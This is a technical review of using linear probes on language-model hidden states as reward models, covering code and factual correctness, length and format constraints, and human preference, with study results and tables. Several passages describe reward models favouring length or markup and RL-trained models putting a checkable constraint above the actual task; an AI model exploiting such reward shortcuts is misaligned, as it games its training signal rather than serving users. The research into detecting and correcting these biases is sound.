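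| Qwen3-Coder, end of problem | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.755 | 0.531 |
| gpt-oss, judging prompt | 0.851 | 0.772 | 0.704 | 0.609 |
| gpt-oss, end of code | 0.864 | 0.781 | 0.673 | 0.623 |
| gpt-oss, end of problem | 0.720 | 0.524 | 0.669 | 0.478 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem had practically the same pooled AUROC as the probes given the program too. The problem-only probe's within-problem AUROC should be exactly 0.5, because the hidden state at the end of the problem is the same for all ten programs. The small departures from 0.5 are presumably numerical noise. Given that noise, a within-problem AUROC like 0.553 means little, so the probe on the judging prompt hardly distinguished good programs from bad ones.

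Within-problem AUROC is the probability that the head picks the correct program when exactly one of two programs for the same problem is correct. If each program independently has a 50% chance of being correct, using the end-of-code probe to choose between two raises accuracy to 56% for Qwen3-Coder and 64% for gpt-oss, even though Qwen3-Coder has a slightly higher pooled AUROC.

A linear head can rank programs for the same problem fairly well, as it did for gpt-oss. But this advantage largely disappeared when the programming language changed, which suggests that the probe had learned signs of failure specific to one language. With a new language, no method that Campos and colleagues tried for predicting correctness had a within-problem AUROC above 0.64. For Qwen3-Coder, the best method was the model's own probability of "Yes" on the judging prompt, which needs no training and reached 0.629.

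The labels may partly explain the weak rankings. The researchers trained the probe on individually labelled programs, which rewards it for recognising hard problems. They also tried pairing a passing and a failing program for each problem, subtracting their hidden states, and using the direction in which these differences vary most. This method did no better than the probe at ranking programs for the same problem when the language changed. That isn't a full test of training on pairs, because the Bradley-Terry loss would favour the direction that best separates passing from failing programs, which need not be the direction of greatest variation.

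### Scoring facts and worked solutions

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that a linear head can rank short factual answers to the same question. It defines a model's knowledge of a fact, relative to a scoring method, as pairwise accuracy within a question, which is the share of pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer where the method scores the correct answer higher. It then tests whether a score from hidden states does better on this measure than scores from the model's output.

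Their test had about 1,700 questions on four relations that are hard to guess: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had a language model label each answer by comparing it with the correct one. The internal score came from a linear classifier on the hidden state for a question and an answer, trained on other questions about the same relations. The output scores were the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the researchers asked the model whether the answer was correct.

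The linear classifier did better than every output score on all three models, by an average of 40% in relative terms, which would raise a 50% share of correctly ordered pairs to 70%. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Llama-3-8B. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above all the incorrect ones even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the highest-scoring sampled answer gave a relative improvement of 12% over the model's default answer.

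Each comparison stays within one question, so these results avoid the problem with pooled AUROC. But the classifier was trained on labelled examples of the same four relations, while the output scores used no labels, so part of the gap may come from that training. Record labels and manufacturers also recur across questions, so the classifier could gain something by learning which of them are often correct.

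For mathematics, several strong results come from nonlinear heads. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier called LiLaVe for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 questions per dataset. It takes the hidden states of a solution's last 16 tokens at five layers, scores each of these 80 states with gradient-boosted decision trees, and averages the scores. In early trials, logistic regression performed worse than the trees. This is only weak evidence against a linear head, because the researchers trained a single classifier on the states from all 80 locations, with the layer and token number as extra inputs. Decision trees can apply different rules to different layers, but logistic regression must use the same weights for all of them.

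Pooled AUROC does not always predict performance in best-of-N selection, as the programming results show, though Piotrowski and colleagues, who measured it, took the two to be directly related. Hidden states at the first few tokens of a solution also predicted correctness better than chance, most clearly on the competition problems of MATH. Since so little of the solution exists at that point, much of this signal probably reflects the question. This is an advantage in one use of LiLaVe, where the model writes one solution and samples more for a majority vote only if the first gets a low score. A score that reflects how hard the question is can save computation here even if it cannot correctly rank solutions to the same question.

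A linear head can nevertheless detect a signal of correctness among solutions to the same mathematics question. SWIFT without its gate beat much larger reward models at choosing solutions to MATH problems, and only accuracy in comparing solutions to the same problem helps with that choice.

### What the head adds to the model's output

The model's output probabilities need no labelled training data, so a head is worth training only if it beats them. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) examined probes that predict errors in 14 models. Controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probes' signal on average. The strength of the remaining signal depended on the model's architecture and training, and Carmichael could not recover that signal from the output.

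A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show how much it adds to a predictor based on the model's output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), hidden states predicted errors better on a task about whether an identifier exists in a database than on multiple-choice questions. But adding them to an output-based predictor raised the AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama on the identifier task, compared with 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple choice. For Qwen, predicting errors only from which identifier was involved already gave an AUROC of 0.98, so there was little left to add.

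The answer can also depend on how one reads the output. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of getting a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Cloze scoring gives the model the question and computes the probability of each option's text. Lettered scoring shows the model all the options with letters and compares the probabilities of the letters. The linear head was the mean hidden state of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones, estimated from 50 labelled questions. The study tested it on 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters.

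On three benchmarks of science and general knowledge, the head beat cloze scoring in 34 of 36 model-benchmark pairs. But it was less accurate than the best lettered baseline in all 36, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points. With 200 labelled questions, the gap was still 8.2 to 12.8 points. A head fitted by logistic regression did about as well as the mean-difference head, so the simple fitting method doesn't explain the gap.

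*Correctness Is a Direction*, an earlier text by Armstrong and colleagues, concluded the opposite, that hidden states contain much more information about correctness than the output. It used only cloze scoring as its baseline. The current abstract, from October 2026, still reports an advantage over cloze scoring, so the stronger baseline probably explains the reversal. The earlier claim that hidden states far outperform the output on knowledge questions no longer holds.

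This result counts against heads fitted to a few labelled examples, but not against linear readouts in general. The log-odds between two letters are linear in the last hidden state, and so are the log-odds of "Yes" against "No". The lettered format also lets the model compare all the options before the readout, which may explain part of that format's lead. If the output ranks answers well, someone building a reward model can use that readout directly or start training w from it.

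TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was an exception. There the head was more accurate than the output in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 points, although it had no advantage for Qwen2.5-14B. A direction computed without the questions, from the answers alone, kept 96% of the head's accuracy. This is possible because many TruthfulQA answers are true or false by themselves. A head that ignored the question would fail on "Canberra" and "Paris", where the better answer depends on the country in the question. The direction also worked on separate true and false statements without further training, so it probably measures more than the typical wording of TruthfulQA's correct answers.

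### Does a correctness head work on other tasks?

A head for correctness would be most valuable if it could be trained where labels are easy to get and used where they are hard to get. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Answer Needed* with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they took the mean hidden state at the end of trivia questions it went on to answer correctly, subtracted the mean for those it got wrong, and used the resulting direction to predict success on other questions. For comparison, they trained logistic regression on a separate model's text embeddings of the same trivia questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models.

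| Test questions | Direction in hidden states | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The embeddings were slightly better on trivia for five of the six models, but the direction transferred much better to other knowledge questions and even to arithmetic such as "What is 5 plus 2?". It failed on GSM8K, where a problem takes several steps. Training on about 2,560 trivia questions gave the same results as training on the full set of 48,540, and performance on GSM8K stayed near chance at every size.

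A direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well there, so the hidden states do contain some information about success on GSM8K, despite the earlier failure. But different datasets give different directions. Directions from the smaller datasets were mostly close to orthogonal, though those for cities and notable people were more similar to each other and to the trivia direction. The researchers suspect that some directions capture features of a dataset that happen to correlate with success. The trivia direction transferred best, probably because the variety of trivia questions makes such features less useful.

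Armstrong and colleagues found a similar pattern when scoring complete answers. Directions from different knowledge benchmarks agreed with each other, while those from TruthfulQA were nearly orthogonal to them. However, their earlier text described the knowledge directions as nearly orthogonal to each other too, which weakens the evidence for separate kinds of correctness. Accuracy on a new task is better evidence than the angle between two directions.

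For code, Campos and colleagues trained their probes on LiveCodeBench and tested them on BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries. They also did the reverse. The table gives pooled AUROCs for predicting whether a program is correct, with the model's probability of "Yes" as a baseline. In each heading, the training benchmark comes first and the test benchmark second.

| Model and score | Live → Live | Live → Big | Big → Big | Big → Live |
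|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, linear probe | 0.844 | 0.656 | 0.688 | 0.697 |
| Qwen3-Coder, probability of "Yes" | 0.815 | 0.650 | 0.648 | 0.815 |
| gpt-oss, linear probe | 0.793 | 0.575 | 0.649 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss, probability of "Yes" | 0.723 | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.721 |

The probe beat the baseline on the benchmark it was trained on, though only negligibly for gpt-oss on BigCodeBench. On a different benchmark, it matched the baseline at best. The drop from 0.844 to 0.656 overstates the loss from transfer, because every method predicts less accurately on BigCodeBench. A probe trained on BigCodeBench itself reached 0.688, which is a fairer comparison. Much of what transfers is the ability to recognize difficult problems, which a reward model can't use.

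A head can also predict whether the model's verdict on a program is correct, rather than whether the program itself is correct. For example, the verdict is correct when the model rejects a faulty program. Linear probes trained for this task on LiveCodeBench had AUROCs of 0.70 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.83 for gpt-oss, but both fell to 0.48 on BigCodeBench, slightly below chance.

Campos and colleagues tried to make the heads more robust by restricting their input to six directions in the hidden state that have a causal role in the verdict. To find these directions, they copied the part of one program's hidden state that lies along them into another program's hidden state, and adjusted the directions until the model gave the second program the first one's verdict. When the programming language changed, a linear probe limited to these six directions predicted the reliability of Qwen3-Coder's verdicts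 with an AUROC of 0.728, against 0.668 for the probe on the full hidden state. Random sets of six directions did much worse, so the improvement didn't come from having fewer inputs.

The method gave no such advantage when predicting program correctness or when applied to gpt-oss. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the six numbers transferred the verdict more than 90% of the time, but a probe on them predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58. The directions that control a verdict can therefore contain little information about whether it is right.

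### When the backbone has not done the check

Some probes fail because the hidden state may not encode the property they are meant to predict, which is a more basic problem than the choice of training data. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares two properties that a probe might predict, whether a model refuses a question or makes up an answer, and whether its answer is correct. The model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so its hidden states must contain that information in some form. Correctness also depends on facts about the world, which the model may not represent. A hidden-state probe for correctness beat the best baseline built from prompt features by only 2.4 percentage points overall, which is within the noise, and was 2.5 points worse than the baseline on one group of questions.

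A linear head can't single out a correct answer from its signed error alone. For example, the claims that 17 + 25 is 41, 42 and 43 have errors of −1, 0 and 1. If the hidden state contains only this error, the head's score is a weight w times the error plus a constant. The correct answer's score is then halfway between the other two for any w, so it can never be the only highest score. To reward correctness, the head needs the absolute value of the error, which it can't compute itself but a feed-forward layer in the backbone easily can.

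A linear head may do well on a test without detecting whether answers are correct. If 80% of the wrong answers in the data are too low, a head that gives larger numbers higher scores will rank the correct answer above the wrong one in 80% of the pairs. It will do equally well on held-out pairs with the same bias, but it will fail on answers from a model whose mistakes are usually too high.

In harder calculations, the hidden state may not represent the error. For the claim that 4,837 × 2,916 is 14,104,692, the state may well contain all the digits needed to check it. But if the state is only a sum of separate contributions from the problem and the proposed product, a linear head ranks proposed products in the same order for every multiplication problem. If the backbone hasn't already multiplied the numbers and compared the result with the claim, training w on more labelled multiplications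 doesn't help, since w·h is only a weighted sum. A nonlinear head could in principle do the calculation, but it would have to learn multiplication from the reward labels.

What a head can detect therefore depends on why an answer is wrong. When the backbone computed the right value but random sampling picked a different token, the hidden states may show a conflict between the two that a head can learn to detect. Gekhman and colleagues' study shows that such unused information exists, since the classifier ranked first some facts that the model never produced. If the backbone computed the wrong value and the answer agrees with it, there may be no conflict to find. The head can then use only indirect signs, such as long numbers or a kind of problem that the model often gets wrong. Most of these signs are properties of the question, so they raise the pooled AUROC without changing how the head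 ranks answers to the same question.

The same limit applies to programs. Whether a program passes its tests can depend on thousands of steps of execution, but a transformer processes each token in a fixed number of layers. Letting the model write out its reasoning gives it more steps. When Campos and colleagues let gpt-oss reason about 498 programs before giving a verdict, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on correct and incorrect programs) rose from 62.4% to 67.8%, using about 1,100 extra tokens per program. A head that reads the hidden state after this reasoning can use its result.

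When an exact check is available, such as a calculator or a set of unit tests, running it is better than training a head to predict the outcome. The head is then most useful for deciding which problems to check first, because this only requires recognising difficult problems, which it can do.

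## Can it score format and style?

A reader can judge format and style from the text alone. Some of these properties are still much harder than others for a linear head on the last hidden state to score, because they differ in what the backbone has to compute.

| Kind of property | Example | What the last hidden state must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Local marker | French, a formal tone, a closing "I hope this helps" | A trait of the most recent text |
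| Accumulated quantity | Number of words or bullets | A running total |
| Exact constraint | "At least 300 words", "no commas" | A precise total, or a trace of one event anywhere in the answer |
| Match with the request | A formal reply to a prompt that asks for formality | The result of comparing answer and prompt |

### Language and tone

Next-token training encourages a model to represent language and tone because they help predict almost every token. A French text usually continues in French, and an angry one usually stays angry. *AdaptiveK* (2025) summarises a 2023 study in which Tigges and colleagues found sentiment along a single direction, and moving the hidden state along it changed the sentiment of the model's output. *Activations as Features* (2025) counts sentiment and language among the concepts that linear probes had already found, but describes writing quality as an open question.

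A closing phrase should be even easier to detect, since it is only a few tokens from the end. The final token's hidden state is less reliable for judging the tone of a whole answer, because a probe may score a reply that starts rudely and ends politely as polite. Averaging the hidden states over the answer is safer.

### Length and other totals

Length is the easiest total for a linear head to read because a transformer needs information about positions to model word order. The final token's position is the length of the prompt plus the length of the answer. If two answers share a prompt, their final positions differ only by the difference in answer length, so a head that reads only the position can rank them by length.

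In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) predicted the length of Qwen2.5-7B's answers from its hidden states. At the last generated token, the predictions correlated strongly with the true length from about layer 2 onwards. At the first generated token, before the rest of the answer was written, the correlation was negligible until about layer 10. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) used a similar method to predict how many tokens a model had generated so far.

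Predicting how many tokens are still to come is harder. In *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B was off by 37 tokens on average on GSM8K, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat guessing the median of a new dataset in 29 of 44 cases, but probes trained on counting exercises did so in only 2 of 28. A reward head should do better because it scores a finished answer and doesn't have to forecast the remaining length. The uneven transfer is still a reason to test a length probe on the kind of text it will score.

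A token's position doesn't indicate how many bullets the response contains. Attention computes weighted averages over tokens, so it can easily produce the share of tokens that are bullets. The backbone then has to multiply that share by the response's length to produce a count that a linear head can read.

### Exact limits

Suppose the hidden state contains the exact word count L. A head that outputs L as the score ranks every answer that meets a 300-word minimum above every answer that falls short, and it works for any other minimum too. It also ranks a 900-word answer above a 300-word one, although both comply. A head that outputs −L works for maximums. No single linear head on L can handle both minimums and maximums, because the correct sign depends on the prompt, as it did for lists. A request for exactly 300 words requires scoring by the distance |L − 300|, which isn't linear in L.

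Errors in the head's length estimates matter most near the limit. If the errors are independent across answers and have a standard deviation of 20 words, the head ranks a 305-word answer above a 295-word one only 64% of the time.

A single comma in a 400-token answer breaks a ban on commas. A linear probe can probably detect that comma from the last hidden state only if the model is keeping track of the ban. The comma is easy to detect from the hidden state at its own token, so taking the maximum score over all tokens suits this rule better.

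### Does the answer match the request?

In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) trained probes to detect whether a text follows an instruction. They used three chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and nine kinds of instruction: character count, word count, JSON format, including a word, excluding a word, topic, sentiment, toxicity and register (formal or informal). To create violations, they paired a prompt with an answer that followed another instruction of the same kind, such as a 20-word sentence for a prompt with an instruction to write five words. If the swaps are balanced, neither the prompt nor the answer alone reveals whether they match. A linear probe can then succeed only if the backbone has already compared the two.

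The best linear probes were about 85% to 95% accurate while the model read the answer, and accuracy peaked at the end-of-sequence marker. This is good evidence that chat models compute such comparisons and that the final token is a reasonable place to read them. But most violations were easy to spot. The requested word counts ranged from 2 to 21, so two different random requests differ by 7 words on average, and only one pair in ten differs by a single word.

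Probes for counts and JSON passed 0.9 within the first few layers, while those for tone and topic peaked later. That is surprisingly early for a model to compare a requested number with a running total. The probes may have picked up other differences between the texts, which came from several language models and public datasets.

Probe accuracy was close to 0.5 before the answer began, and Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models monitor constraints as they write instead of planning for them. Their design can't show this, because the hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same whichever text follows, so no probe could beat chance there. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, probed for whether models' own answers followed the instructions and found a signal at the first token. The signal carried over to new tasks but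 hardly at all to new kinds of instruction.

Rocchetti and Ferrara also found that probes transferred poorly between kinds of instruction, and that one probe trained on all nine kinds did worse than specialised probes. Scoring format with linear heads will therefore probably need a separate head for each kind of rule.

### Linear heads against a fine-tuned verifier

Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, trained one linear head per kind of rule and compared the heads with fine-tuned models. They took the hidden states of a frozen Qwen3-4B at the final token and joined those from all 36 layers into one vector of 92,160 numbers. They trained linear heads on this vector for four benchmarks:

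- IFEval, a set of instructions with checkable constraints such as a minimum number of words. It has 25 types of constraint, and the 15 types with at least 100 training examples each got a head.
- ContractNLI, which asks whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each of 17 statements. Each statement got a head with three outputs.
- BeaverTails, which asks whether an answer is harmful, with one head.
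- PRM800K, which asks whether a step in a mathematical solution is correct, also with one head.

The researchers' own verifier, VFM, also ends in a linear head, but it receives each criterion as a question after the text, and they trained its whole backbone. They first trained it on 394,000 examples with about 321,000 different criteria, then fine-tuned it on each benchmark. The table gives the range over three fine-tuned models: VFM, a variant with less regularisation, and a control without the first training stage. IFEval and PRM800K scores are balanced accuracies. The others are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The ContractNLI score is the average F1 over its three labels.

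| Benchmark | Training examples per head | Linear heads | Qwen3-4B, prompted | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Under 1,000 on average | 83.5 | 56.1 | 94.6–95.8 |
| ContractNLI | 423 | 47.6 | 51.5 | 84.1–84.6 |
| BeaverTails | 10,000 | 81.2 | 49.8 | 82.6–83.5 |
| PRM800K | 11,144 | 76.7 | 74.2 | 80.3–82.1 |

The fine-tuned models beat the linear heads on all four benchmarks. On harmfulness, where a single head had 10,000 examples, the gap was only about 2 points. On format it was 11 to 12 points, and the heads' IFEval score is somewhat inflated because it leaves out the 10 rarest types of constraint. The heads still did far better on IFEval than the same model prompted for a verdict, which often carried out the instruction instead of judging the answer.

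Pitis and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning recovers a signal that linear readouts of frozen hidden states miss. Part of the gap could equally plausibly come from the heads' training data. A head with 92,160 weights per output, trained on 423 contracts, could fit random labels perfectly. The fine-tuned models could also learn from the examples for all criteria together.

Giving the model the question before the readout probably helped too. Before training, VFM is the original Qwen3-4B with a head made of the output matrix's rows for "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". It already separated supported from contradicted statements in ContractNLI with an AUROC of 0.82, so much of the information was linearly readable once the question was in the input. On IFEval, its AUROC was only 0.55. The study didn't include a head trained on the frozen backbone with the question appended, which would have shown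 how much of the gap takes a new backbone to close.

Running one head per criterion takes little compute. A thousand heads on a stored vector of this size take about 92 million multiplications, a tiny fraction of the compute needed to process the text. VFM needs 1.8 seconds on a modern GPU to check 1,000 criteria against a text of about 4,000 tokens. Labelling takes much more work. At 500 examples each, a thousand heads would need half a million labels, and every new rule would need its own labelled examples, whereas VFM accepts a new rule as text. This matters for deployed assistants, which can be subject to many rules. Pitis and colleagues estimate that about 2,100 legal provisions applied to New York City's chatbot for businesses.

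### When a few lines of code are better

A program that counts words or parses JSON is a better reward for these rules than a linear head. Every constraint in IFEval comes with a short Python function that checks it, and functions like these also produced the labels for the probes. A perfect head could therefore only match the code, and the actual heads were wrong about one time in six. The program also needs no labels and works for any limit.

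In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used such checks as the reward in reinforcement learning. One 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on 58 new types of constraint, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The trained models tended to prioritize the constraint over the task, for example when asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. The researchers suggest adding a reward for human preference, which no short program can compute.

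Code can check many format rules, but far from all requests. In *One Battle After Another* (2025), a benchmark for conversations with changing instructions, rules can check nine of the 12 groups of constraints, and a language model judges the rest. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) had a language model write checks for real requests to a company's assistants, and about 33% of the sampled requests passed its quality filters. Tone and register usually need a learned score, and they are the properties a linear head predicts most easily.

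### Why a head trained for quality learns style

Style is easy for a linear probe to read, which becomes a problem when the labels are meant to measure something else. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that preferred answers in preference datasets tend to be longer than rejected ones, and that reinforcement learning strongly amplifies a slight skew toward length. Annotators may prefer longer answers because they are more complete, or only because they look thorough. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models favoured structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time, and traced such biases to the training data.

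A linear head can give length more weight than quality even if both predict the labels equally well. Suppose that preferred answers are on average 0.5 better and 0.5 longer, and that each difference has a standard deviation of 1. The hidden state encodes length exactly but quality with independent noise, which raises the variance of the encoded quality difference from 1 to 5. For independent, normally distributed differences, the Bradley-Terry loss gives each feature a weight proportional to its mean difference divided by its variance. Quality gets 0.5/5 = 0.1 and length gets 0.5/1 = 0.5, five times as much.

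| Test pairs | Head that uses both | Head that uses only quality |
|---|---|---|
| Better answers tend to be longer, as in training | 71% | 59% |
| Length is unrelated to quality | 54% | 59% |
| Better answers tend to be shorter | 36% | 59% |

The head that relies on length looks much better on held-out pairs from the same dataset. Its weakness appears only when the relation between length and quality changes.

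Even a few bad labels can bias a reward model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) induced a format bias by adding pairs of answers with identical content and labeling the bold version (0.7% of training pairs) or the list version (1.4%) as preferred. The formula for w shows why so few pairs can be enough to bias a linear probe. The difference vector of each such pair contains only the effect of the markup. If no other pairs push w the opposite way, only the penalty limits its growth in that direction.

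### Finding the shortcut

The first check is to split the test pairs by whether the preferred answer is the longer one, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does. A head that relies on length will be accurate when the preferred answer is longer and inaccurate when it is shorter. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a stricter test, keeping only pairs in which human voters rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much markup.

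A model that sees only surface features provides a better reference than chance. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, a linear probe's best score was 0.97, but only 17 points of that were an improvement over such a baseline. (For human preference, one can turn this comparison into a score of its own.)

### Removing length and markup

One way to remove the shortcut is regression. The surface features are simple counts: *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, among others. If s is the list of counts for an answer, one fits a matrix B by least squares so that B(s⁺ − s⁻) predicts the difference vector h⁺ − h⁻ as well as possible. One then trains the head on what remains:

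δ̃ = (h⁺ − h⁻) − B(s⁺ − s⁻).

A new answer's score is w·(h − Bs), so the correction requires counting the same features at scoring time. Di Cicco used this method to remove prompt length from a correctness probe. In the example above, it would leave the head that uses only quality. Accuracy on the original kind of test pair would fall from 71% to 59%, but the head would still work when the bias changes.

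Another way is to change the training pairs. If both answers in every pair have the same length and markup, their difference vectors contain little direct information about either, so w can learn little about them. Exact matches are rare in existing data, so one can also create pairs by rewriting an answer with more padding or more bullets and labelling the original as preferred. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, fine-tuning reward models on such counterfactual pairs reduced their average disagreement with human judgments by 6.9 percentage points. The gain was modest, but the method needs no surface counts at scoring time. Deleting the biased pairs is simpler, but in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, it removed only part of the bias and substantially reduced performance on a general benchmark.

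### What the corrections miss

Removing one feature can make the head rely more on another, which is the central warning of *Reward Bias Substitution*. Long answers tend to have more headings, more examples and a more confident tone. If the regression includes only length, the head can still use the part of these features that length doesn't explain. Linear regression also leaves nonlinear effects, such as a difference between answers with and without bullets.

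Regressing out length can also remove too much. If complete answers are longer, the regression also removes the part of the hidden state's information about completeness that correlates with length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested recent reward models on school mathematics, where short and long solutions can be equally correct, and found that some even penalise verbose answers. Its sensible criterion is that length shouldn't change the reward when correctness is the same, and in particular shouldn't make a wrong answer score above a right one. A head can meet this criterion and still give longer answers higher scores on average if they are more often correct.

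A fixed correction also treats every prompt alike, although some users want detail and others want one sentence. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study by Bu and colleagues that tested two remedies, balancing the lengths in the training data and using two heads to separate length from quality. Both made rewards depend less on length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which annotators preferred the longer answer.

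## Can it score how good people find an answer?

People who choose between two answers respond to correctness, completeness, tone, length and anything else they notice, so their choices measure a mixture of properties. A linear head can score such a mixture if each property is linearly decodable and people always weigh the properties in the same way. If the head wᵢ scores property i and people give that property the weight gᵢ, the total is

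Σ gᵢ(wᵢ·h) = (Σ gᵢwᵢ)·h,

which is again a single linear head. The assumption of fixed weights is the doubtful part. Readers of a tax guide care more about accuracy than warmth, and readers of a condolence letter care more about warmth.

We can estimate the highest accuracy such a head could reach from how often people agree with each other. *Opening LLM Judges* puts the agreement between two annotators at 64.6% on MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons between chatbots' answers. Suppose annotators choose independently and each picks the more popular answer with probability p, which is the same for every pair of answers. Two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.646 when p is 0.77. A head that always picked the more popular answer would then match a single annotator 77% of the time, the best possible result under this simple model. A head can therefore exceed the 64.6% agreement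 between people without judging better than they do.

### Comparing two answers and scoring one

Much of the evidence comes from pairwise probes. The prompt contains a question x, two answers A and B, and an instruction to choose the better one. The linear head takes the hidden state h(x, A, B) at the position where the model would output its choice, and predicts which answer people preferred. A single-answer probe takes h(x, y) after one answer y and returns a score for it, so only this kind of probe is a reward model without modification.

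The pairwise task is probably easier for the backbone, which can compare the two answers directly and detect, for example, that they disagree about a date. But a pairwise probe can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, so its results may not form a consistent ranking. Comparing every pair among 16 answers in both orders also takes 240 forward passes, each over two answers, while a single-answer probe takes 16. Reinforcement learning requires a score for each new answer, and a pairwise probe can score an answer only relative to another one.

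The order of the answers matters because language models are often biased toward the first or the second. One remedy is to subtract the hidden state for one order from the hidden state for the other and train the head on the difference. This cancels any constant position bias, and swapping the answers reverses the sign of the score.

### A probe built from contrast pairs

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, gave a model two answers followed by a statement that the better answer is Choice 1, then ran the same prompt with "Choice 2" in the statement instead. From each version they took the top-layer hidden state at the final token, "1" or "2", and subtracted that version's mean over the dataset to remove the effect of the token itself. Their probe is a logistic regression on the difference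 between the two centred states. They also tried a probe that finds its direction without labels, by taking the direction along which these differences vary most.

On MT-Bench, both versions reached an F1 score of about 0.8 against the majority vote of human judges, and both did better than prompting the same models for a verdict. The researchers also ran tests on six other datasets, three with human ratings of summaries and stories and three that test common sense. They used models from four families, with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. The label-free probe beat prompting in all but one case, with the smallest model.

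Probes trained on 5,000 labelled examples did better still. They also beat Gemma 2 models of three sizes that Maiya and colleagues fine-tuned on the same examples, either in full or with adapters. The fine-tuning made only one pass through the data, and the researchers expect it to outperform probes once labels are plentiful. They split each dataset at random, so a summary in a training pair may well also appear in a test pair, which would inflate the scores of both the probes and the fine-tuned models.

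The labelled probes transferred poorly between datasets of human ratings. With Llama 3.1 70B, labelled probes trained on one of the three rating datasets and tested on another had F1 scores of 0.62 to 0.67, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 for the label-free probes. Labelled probes from two of the common-sense datasets also did better on the human ratings, at 0.71 to 0.78. The label-free direction probably represents whether the model agrees with the appended statement, and agreement means much the same in every dataset. The probes trained on human ratings seem to have also learned features specific to their training dataset.

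Another test removed the probe's direction from the final token's hidden state at every layer. This changed the F1 score of the models' own verdicts on MT-Bench by at most 0.03, so they evidently don't depend on that direction when they judge.

### When the model's verdict is wrong

*Opening LLM Judges*, from September 2026, is the largest study of this kind, with 64 open-weight evaluators and 14 datasets. Its main comparison tests 50 language models, prompted as pairwise judges, on eight preference benchmarks. The other evaluators are nine reward models with scalar outputs and five very large language models.

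The study uses two small probes. The smaller one, the lens probe, applies the model's output matrix to the hidden state at each layer, which gives the verdict the model would output if it stopped at that layer. It then learns one weight per layer and a bias, or 41 numbers for a 40-layer model. The larger one compresses the hidden states themselves to 48 numbers and learns a weight for each. Both probes combine the two answer orders.

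In the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, the answer that looks better on the surface follows the instruction less well. Averaged over both answer orders, the 50 judges' verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time. The lens probe matched them 75.8% of the time and the larger probe 84.6%, without any change to the judges.

| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict | Verdict, both orders | Lens probe | Larger probe |
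|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench, easy part | 77 | 69.0 | 81.5 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 55.5 |

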